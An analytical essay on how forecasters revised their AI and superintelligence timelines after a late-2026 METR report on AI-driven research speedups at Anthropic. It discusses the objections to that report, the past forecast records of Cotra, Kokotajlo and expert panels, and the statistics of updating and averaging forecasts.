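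Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why, using the case where progress doubles. AI capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each had been responsible for half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If algorithms had been responsible for two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

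Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of each. If experimental compute stays on its old trend, Cotra's range of 2 to 3 times faster improvement requires 4 to 9 times as much work from researchers.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests that AI may now be speeding up researchers about tenfold. She calls the figure very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

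Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. The speedup from AI was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the project's own grading had found that benchmarks and other quantitative measures of progress itself were behind it.

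To turn the speedup into a date, they first tried several simple extrapolations of when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

| Method | What it extends into the future | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's recent improvement at judging which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
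| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing benefit of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improvements that keep building on each other | Some time in 2027 |

The first method assumes that the recent pace continues without accelerating, and it still gives a date of 2027 for SAR. It is therefore the most useful of the five for someone who doubts that AI progress will accelerate itself. The labour method gives the latest date, which could be too late or too early. The authors think steady exponential growth may be too cautious an assumption, but the staff reports may be too optimistic.

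The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks because most of them depend on a few measurements from one company. An error in those measurements would move several of the dates together. Davidson's model has a further limitation: it applies only if software improvements can keep compounding without much more hardware.

The authors then returned to their full model, which simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about how AI research works. They kept the assumptions unchanged but selected only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs the median date for SAR was February 2027, only three months later. This is earlier than the simple extrapolations gave, partly because AI in the selected runs already tends to have better research judgement, and partly because the full model includes the effect of further automation.

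When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates became later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the typical rise in the runs they had selected only for reaching 1.7 in November, even though it sounds very fast.

Selecting runs in this way assumes that the 1.7 is correct, which is risky when it was so unlikely under the model. Someone who trusted the old model completely would think there was a 4% chance that AI was really speeding up progress that much. Suppose METR would report such a figure 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. With these two invented numbers, the report would be right only one time in five (0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, against 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096). Anyone who believes the 1.7 also has to believe that the model's 4% was too low.

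That belief is reasonable, because METR had seen a lot of private evidence and Anthropic had already been reporting high figures in its own documents. But it means the model was wrong about something important. The modelers looked at several explanations, including wrong settings and missing mechanisms, but could not reach strong conclusions. Model runs that match the speedup for the wrong reason could give the wrong date for SAR.

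Their final forecasts are later than February. All of them now think SAR will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In January, his median for TED-AI had been December 2030, and Lifland's had been January 2035.

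Some of this movement came before METR's report. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR's report was the largest single reason for the November change, though the authors say many other things influenced them. They say they published in a hurry and may have made modelling mistakes, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

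### The other revisions

Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She wrote in her post that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, gives superintelligence within a year. That isn't necessarily her own median forecast.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made one of the largest revisions. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI and less demanding than the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. He thinks AI as good as the best humans at AI research is only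 a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months.

Patel cites METR's report as evidence, but says his views had been changing for three months. He had been arguing with people about the question and watching AI advance in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answers. He came to think that AI would make similar progress in much of AI research.

Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, gave three days of talks and then an interview to Dwarkesh Patel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that if nobody slows down, there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government" within a year. Christiano's milestone is more demanding than TED-AI, so his 1 in 3 may not be far from the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65%.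 Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also gives a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if the companies go as fast as they can. That estimate is about what happens on the way to superintelligence or after it arrives, not about when it arrives.

Not everybody moved this far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a late-November discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher with much longer timelines. Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50%, and Erdil around 20%, that before 2029 an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that year to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. But both thought a 20% chance was enough to justify serious planning.

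### Does the forecast follow from the report?

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later in the month he took much of it back. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he makes four technical objections and complains that people's updates are suspiciously asymmetric.

METR's report is about AI research and gives no evidence on whether an AI that can do all AI research will soon be able to do everything else. People with long timelines often think this last step will be slow, because other fields need data that an AI company can't produce for itself. If someone gives SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and thinks there is a 50% chance that TED-AI would then follow before the end of the year, they should give TED-AI a 30% chance in 2027. METR's report can be a reason to raise the 60%, but not to change the 50%.

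Tadepalli is right about this. Patel answers that automated research will produce so much progress in a single year that expert-level AI in every field will follow soon after, and Mowshowitz thinks much the same. That may be correct, but people could have made this argument before November. The objection also does not affect the SAR forecast.

Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as an explanation, but not faster growth in the compute that researchers use for experiments. He cites a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which twice the usual experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly increased experimental compute, because if AI makes researchers more productive, the company should want to give them more of it.

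If so, AI must be helping researchers much less than Cotra calculated. In her simple model, doubling experimental compute halves the speedup needed in researchers' work, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

AI arguably still deserves some of the credit, since it was the reason for buying more compute. But an acceleration that depends on compute is less likely to keep compounding, because extra compute requires chips, electricity and money, while software can in principle improve itself faster and faster.

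Tadepalli expects experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. If each accounts for half of the extra 0.9 in METR's figure, AI alone would make progress about 1.45 times as fast. That is well below 1.7, but above the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz reports Greenblatt had forecast for the year. Someone who fully accepted this objection would therefore still have reason to shorten their timeline, though by less than the AI Futures Project did.

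The third objection is that the speedups people attribute to AI are too large to believe. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because of problems such as its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

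Tadepalli tests a lower figure, in which AI makes each researcher seven times faster. He had used it in his own explainer because in Greenblatt's model it was enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He calculates that if AI did speed up researchers that much, Anthropic would rather lose either 98% of its researchers or 91% of its experimental compute than give up its frontier models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

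The 98% fits an assumption that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Under that assumption, working seven times as fast has the same effect as having 49 times as many people, so the faster team could match its old output with about 2% of its researchers. Something like this is plausible because people get in each other's way, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Even if output grew in direct proportion to team size, a sevenfold speedup would make up for losing six researchers out of seven.

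OpenAI has asked its own researchers a similar question. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of the older model GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, this means AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, that speedup raises the overall pace by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, but not hugely so.

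The survey is weaker evidence against METR than it appears. It compares frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. It also comes from a different company, and it too relies on people's guesses about how productive they are.

A better reason to doubt the sevenfold figure comes from METR's own findings. A company that would give up 98% of its researchers to keep its AI has almost reached SAR, the point at which it would give up all of them. Yet METR found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Both could be true if a few researchers supply a kind of judgement that AI still lacks. The last 2% might then be much harder to replace than the first 98%, and SAR could be further away than the speedup suggests.

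In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold speedup as one where the company would be equally happy with no AI at all if every employee could do four hours of equally good work in each hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it. Cotra infers a tenfold speedup from METR's doubling. Anyone who finds a tenfold speedup absurd can instead conclude that AI did not cause most of the doubling.

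Tadepalli's last technical objection is that Google DeepMind caught up. Like many others, he had stopped counting it as a leading lab because he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to use their better internal models to stay ahead. Then Google's new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks, even though DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic's. If AI help were now the main driver of progress, a lab with weaker models should have fallen further behind.

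This seems to be the weakest of the four. A lab that is behind can copy ideas that others have already tested, and Google has plenty of computing power. Tadepalli grants that the gap between unreleased models probably remains. DeepMind's return is some evidence that no single lab will soon pull away from the rest, but it is weaker evidence about whether all of them are speeding up.

Some public objections drew on everyday experience. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a commenter who used AI all day at work and saw nothing like the gains Patel described. Patel partly agrees. He had argued for a year and a half that current models are less useful because they lack basic learning abilities, and he still thinks a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work. A worker's experience in another field is fair evidence of how useful AI is in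 that field today. It is much weaker evidence about Anthropic, where researchers work on problems that AI handles unusually well and have models that nobody outside can use.

### Catching up and overshooting

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the updates but thought most of them should have happened months earlier. He made only minor changes in response to METR's findings, because he had already made the major ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he wrote that many of the revisions felt like people "fixing their failure to update previously", and asked what they had expected METR to report from inside Anthropic.

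Much of the information was available before METR's report. About six weeks earlier, the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 model gave an estimated speedup of at least 1.5. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an even earlier sign. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. An unpublished version, which METR read, gave a central estimate only slightly under 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. "Less than 2" was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much lower number.

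METR reached a similar conclusion, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), about a warning threshold Anthropic set for itself. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

The complaint is fair when applied to people who had read these figures and expected METR to confirm them, because they should have revised their forecasts in advance. But many people had discounted the companies' claims, with some reason, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. For them, an independent check was new evidence, even if it only matched the company's number. Others had made specific forecasts that turned out too low, including Greenblatt and, according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team. They were right to make a large revision in November, even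 if they had been wrong in the summer.

Mowshowitz also thought some people were now going too far by expecting full superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a possibility. His own probability for SAR in 2027 is under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down and nothing close to SAR exists by the end of 2028, he will be surprised but not shocked. He advises caution about all the extrapolations because, when growth is exponential, a small error in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way, and past measurements of that rate are noisy.

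## How have forecasters' numbers moved over the years?

Mowshowitz complained that people had revised their forecasts too late. If they do this habitually, their older forecasts should show it. Someone who always reacts too little has to keep revising in the same direction to catch up, while someone who overreacts has to keep undoing part of the last revision. Few people have published enough dated forecasts to check for either pattern. Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo have, and their records look quite different.

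### Cotra since 2020

In 2020, Cotra's Bio Anchors work led her to a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2022, her median was 2040 and her probability of arrival by 2036 was 35%. Her odds for 2036 had about tripled, so for her, two years of news and thought had a combined likelihood ratio of about 3. That sounds less dramatic than a ten-year shift in the median.

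Much of her revision came from an argument about what AI would need to be able to do. In 2020 she pictured an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially science. She later decided that automating most of AI research would be enough, since such an AI could soon help build the rest. She also saw models keep improving as they grew, and AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks.

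The Bio Anchors model still contained a large error, according to Astral Codex Ten, which cites a later check by John Crox. Cotra assumed that the available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which she had expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%. She had said at the time that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

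In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model with a median of 2043, 23 years after Cotra's starting point. The time it takes to close a given gap is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the yearly multiple, and the logarithm of 10.7 is 1.85 times that of 3.6. Correcting the multiple therefore shortens the 23 years to about twelve and a half and moves the median to about 2032. Crox's fuller recalculation gives 2030. Cotra's original model put the chance of dates that early below 10%.

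In November 2023, in *AI Timelines*, a discussion with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said four years and Erdil said forty. By early 2026, in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, she expected TED-AI in the early 2030s. Each of her dates is earlier than the one before. TED-AI is also a harder target than automating remote jobs, so her latest revision is somewhat larger than the difference between the dates.

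Ajeya Cotra's short-range forecasts have been both too high and too low. In January 2026 she graded her predictions for 2025 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to reach a combined $17 billion a year when they reached about $30 billion. She then forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours, when the best measured figure was about five hours.

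Seven weeks later Cotra took that back. METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. Her published probability that AI research would be fully automated by then stayed at 10%, but her view of that number had shifted in between. After she published it in January, several other forecasters told her it seemed a bit high, and the new results made it feel about right again.

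In August Cotra checked ten more predictions, this time about particular tasks. She had given AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the results. AI had beaten a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would, solved the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably made a passable visual novel. Among the harder tasks, it was arguable whether AI had produced a publishable mathematics paper, and it was not close to being able to plan a wedding. Cotra thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

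She did not raise her probabilities for the extreme outcomes to match. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Early success on them is therefore weaker evidence about automated research than it first seems, because much of it would have happened even if research stayed hard to automate.

### Kokotajlo since 2018

The AI Futures Project has put together Kokotajlo's past medians for AGI, and the group's later posts extend the list.

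| Date of forecast | Median | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Stated for the "point of no return", not for AGI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | Stated later, looking back |
| December 2022 | 2027 | He had just joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | A new argument from colleagues, and slower gains from pretraining |
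| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster progress in coding |

The early moves, which look enormous, rest on imprecise numbers. Between 2018 and early 2020, Kokotajlo raised his chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by a little over 1.5. His inferred median moved by twenty years because so much of his probability was spread thinly over distant decades. The next twenty-year move mixes forecasts of two different milestones, so some of it may not be a change of mind.

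From December 2022 to January 2025 his median stayed at 2027. Two years without AGI should by themselves have pushed the date later, as Ada's quiet year did, so to keep the same date he needed enough evidence of progress to offset that shift.

During 2025 Kokotajlo moved his date later by more than three years, in several steps. An argument from Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic prompted the first change. It estimates when AI will reach the top of a research benchmark, then adds time for the gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the actual job. Kokotajlo suspected that he found it convincing partly because his intuitions had already shifted in response to events such as the disappointing returns from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

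Kokotajlo and colleagues give two main reasons for the reversal in early 2026. New measurements persuaded Kokotajlo that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the bar for an Automated Coder from handling tasks that take a person three years to handling tasks that take one year, in both cases with 80% reliability. On a steady trend, the lower bar removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, from a forecast that moved by about a year and a half. So perhaps a third of the change came from a new judgement about what the milestone requires rather than from the new measurements.

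By August his median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, about seven months earlier than in April, with a 10% chance before early 2027 and a 10% chance after April 2030. Lifland and colleagues also said that month that all their forecasts now assumed AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. They hadn't made this clear before, though some of them had already been assuming it. For anyone who hadn't, this change alone would make the forecast date earlier.

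The same post put Lifland's median at January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's at January 2029. The three had built the model together and shared its data, but their medians spanned more than two years.

Since 2022, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and then back again, and the November revisions brought his group close to the date he had held until early 2025. A forecaster who was merely slow to accept short timelines would have shifted only toward earlier dates. If anything, the 2025 move to later dates looks like an overreaction, although two changes of direction in one person's record can't establish that. He also gave reasons at the time, and someone who believed in 2025 that the returns from pretraining were fading had grounds to expect a delay, whatever happened afterwards.

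### The same people, asked twice

People who publish their medians are an unusual group, and those who have just changed their minds have more reason to publish. A fixed panel avoids much of this bias. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

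In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel's organisers asked its members how important AI would be by 2040. Members spread their probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at 8 (the century) and agriculture is at 9 (the millennium). Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

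The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's hardly changed. A person could raise their expected level by 0.20 by moving 20 percentage points from "as important as electricity" to "as important as agriculture", which is a real but limited change of view.

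Individual forecasts moved in both directions more than the averages show. Between the two surveys, 15% of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level, but a level is a large step, equal to the distance between electricity and agriculture. The shift was clearer in the level that each person thought most likely. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

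The panel's ratings moved less than one might have expected over these nine months, which included the arrival of coding agents that people could rely on. But the panel was rating AI's effect on society by 2040, which also depends on how fast people adopt it. A member who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity could have become much more confident about early superintelligence and still have moved only a little on this scale.

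The panel also forecast AGI, but there is no earlier round to compare with. AGI here means a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much to run as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

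The condition makes the date earlier than it would be in an unconditional forecast. The typical expert's overall probability by 2050 is only 40%, which is half of 80%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, and interpolating between the two dates suggests that their overall probability passes 50% in the late 2050s. Even so, superforecasters seem to expect AGI sooner than they did in 2022, when those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050.

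In LEAP's first round, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked respondents what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match. They then reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress, though the question had not asked how likely each scenario was. Critics pointed out that someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it should both answer 30%. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025.

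Critics also thought the slow scenario was already fast. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and respondents could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too. That is logically true, but a scale that starts so high may still have made rapid progress seem more normal. The AGI question avoids the other difficulty because it asks directly how probable a majority is.

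### How good were the old numbers?

A forecaster who underestimates progress has made an error but may still have reacted to evidence. Scores are still useful because they show which way people would have needed to move their estimates.

In a survey that opened in late 2024, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI scored their predictions. Most had found the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media posts. They were bullish by ordinary standards, with half expecting machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

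| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

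The forecasters predicted benchmarks well, though OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, early in the survey, which gave later respondents a better starting point. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated baseline in the survey, but correcting it would have brought their forecasts to perhaps $19 billion, still far too low.

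People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected them later. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. The year's results are therefore weak evidence about which timeline is right, and they gave people little reason to move far from their earlier estimates. Lifland and Erdil, for instance, disagree less about how quickly benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean for real work.

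Todd looked at a longer period, the 18 months up to October 2026, and found that almost everybody had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The main exception was company leaders, who were a little too optimistic. Treating their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

He counts himself among those who were too slow. In August 2025 he joined LEAP and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed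 $100 billion in July.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these in September 2026, about 28 years early, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

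Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. A careful forecaster should do this when both are plausible, but it guarantees an underestimate if the faster trend continues. His other mistake was harder to defend. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate.

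The two scorings conflict less than they seem to. Epoch AI's respondents were unusually interested in AI, and their forecasts stopped at the end of 2025. Todd's comparison includes many people who were less interested in the field, and it extends through the first nine months of 2026, when progress was exceptionally fast. Neither covers many independent events, because a single burst of progress can raise mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue together and make a dozen forecasts wrong at once.

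### Do good forecasters take small steps?

Forecasting tournaments offer a much larger record, on questions that had answers within months. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days. The researchers measured how often each person changed a forecast and by how much, then checked whether this predicted accuracy on a separate set of questions.

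The average participant made two forecasts per question, counting the first, and changed the number by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made about five forecasts and changed them by 11 points, although they also worked in teams. People who made small, frequent changes scored about half a standard deviation better than average, and people who made large, rare changes scored about that much worse.

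Small changes went mainly with accurate first forecasts, which left less to correct, so this doesn't mean that one should never change a forecast by much. Frequent changes were unrelated to the accuracy of the first forecast but strongly predicted the accuracy of the last one, because forecasters who made them improved by keeping up with the news.

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether people were reacting too little or too much by recalculating everyone's forecasts with every change up to 30% smaller or larger. The actual sizes were nearly ideal, since making each change 20% to 30% larger improved the final forecasts by only 0.3%. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement in geopolitical forecasts from the same period. Both findings can hold because a person can go back and forth unnecessarily, which adds movement, and still end slightly short of where the evidence points.

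The researchers also gave about half the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in skills such as using base rates and combining sources, which improved accuracy by 8% to 10%. They reported in Scientific American that the trained participants also made smaller and more frequent changes to their forecasts. Since the training was meant to improve accuracy, not to teach a style of updating, the smaller changes may have followed from better initial forecasts.

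This may not fully apply to superintelligence. A tournament forecaster can learn whether her revisions are the right size from the dozens of questions that are settled each year, but the question of when superintelligence arrives will be settled at most once. Starting estimates are also much worse. Somebody who began with Bio Anchors' figure of 30% a year for algorithmic progress and then saw good evidence for 200% needed a large correction, and small steps would only have kept the forecast wrong for longer. News can also arrive all at once, as METR's November report did, which leaves no chance to absorb it gradually.

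The habit of checking frequently seems more likely to transfer to superintelligence timelines, because it helped tournament forecasters take in news that less attentive people missed. A forecaster who reviews her timeline every quarter will usually need to make only small changes. If she needs to make a very large one, she should ask whether the news was really that surprising or whether she had stopped paying attention.

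### When everybody moves together

Cotra's dates have all moved earlier, as have many other people's for much of the time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the median forecasts of fifteen forecasters and forecasting groups, whose definitions roughly match. From 2023 to early 2025, most moved earlier. During 2025, several moved later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecasting site Metaculus, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

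That looks like strong evidence of underreaction in 2023 and again in 2026, but how strong depends on how independent the forecasters are. Suppose ten people are each equally likely to move earlier or later. If each has different evidence, the chance that all ten move earlier is 1 in 1,024. If all ten are reacting to the same piece of news, it is 1 in 2. AI forecasters read the same METR charts and try the same models, so fifteen matching moves may be little more evidence than one. When Lifland shortened his timeline in 2022, he wrote that he "and the crowd" had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

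A long run of revisions in one direction can be exactly right. A forecaster might think there is a 25% chance that AI is on a fast path and a 75% chance that it is on a slow one. Each year brings either a good result or a poor one. Good results come two thirds of the time on the fast path and one third of the time on the slow path, so each good result doubles the odds of the fast path. Under Bayes' rule, four good years in a row would take her from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and then 84%, without her underreacting at any point.

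Before it started, she would have given such a run about a 6% chance. If a hundred other people had started with her views and seen the same results, they would all have revised their forecasts as she did. An observer who counted these as a hundred separate runs would conclude that the whole field was hopelessly slow, even though only one moderately unlikely event had occurred. If progress had been slow, the same people would probably have all moved their forecasts later, and someone would now be accusing them of having believed the hype.

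*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano as writing in March that the world was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2021. He appears to mean that in 2021 he gave progress this fast about a one in ten chance. If so, he was not badly wrong, though someone who had given it a 0.1% chance would have more to explain.

The better test is whether people could have predicted at the time which way their forecasts would move *on average*. FutureSearch's author partly admits that he can, saying that he has a feeling about the direction of his next update and that good Bayesians shouldn't. Thinking one direction more likely can be harmless, as Lewis showed, but if the author expects his date to move earlier on average, he should move it now.

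The swing of late 2025 raises the opposite suspicion, that opinions moved more than AI progress did. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had prepared an episode on why experts' timelines were getting longer, but by the time he published it they were getting shorter again. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later he tried newer ones and said he had never felt so far behind. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Wiblin trusts more than any other single measure, had been rising at about the same fast rate since September 2024, and GPT-5 was on trend even though the public considered it a flop.

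If the trend was steady, people who lengthened their timelines in the autumn and shortened them in the winter were probably reacting too much to individual releases. Their revisions had some justification, though, because the index does not measure everything. Agents became reliable enough to do real work about a year earlier than Wiblin had expected, and revenue grew faster than almost anyone had forecast. But AI was still bad at messy jobs such as running a café. After weighing this evidence in July 2026, Wiblin shortened his own timeline by about a year.

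## How much weight should other people's forecasts get?

The three forecasters who share the AI Futures Project's model still had medians more than two years apart in August 2026. Each knew the others' medians and had good reason to respect them, yet none adopted the average.

An own-reasoning forecast is the probability a person reaches from their own evidence and arguments. An all-things-considered forecast also gives weight to what other people think. Deference means moving one's forecast towards another person's because that person believes it. Almost everyone who follows AI defers to some extent, because nobody can check all the evidence alone.

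### Why averages are hard to beat

Suppose three people give a milestone a 10%, 30% and 80% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.447. The average of their forecasts, 40%, scores 0.36. If the milestone doesn't happen, their mean score is 0.247 and the average forecast scores 0.16. The advantage is 0.087 in both cases because it always equals the variance of the forecasts. Averaging therefore beats picking one of the three at random, and it helps most when they disagree a lot. Picking the best forecast would be better still, but that requires knowing which one it is.

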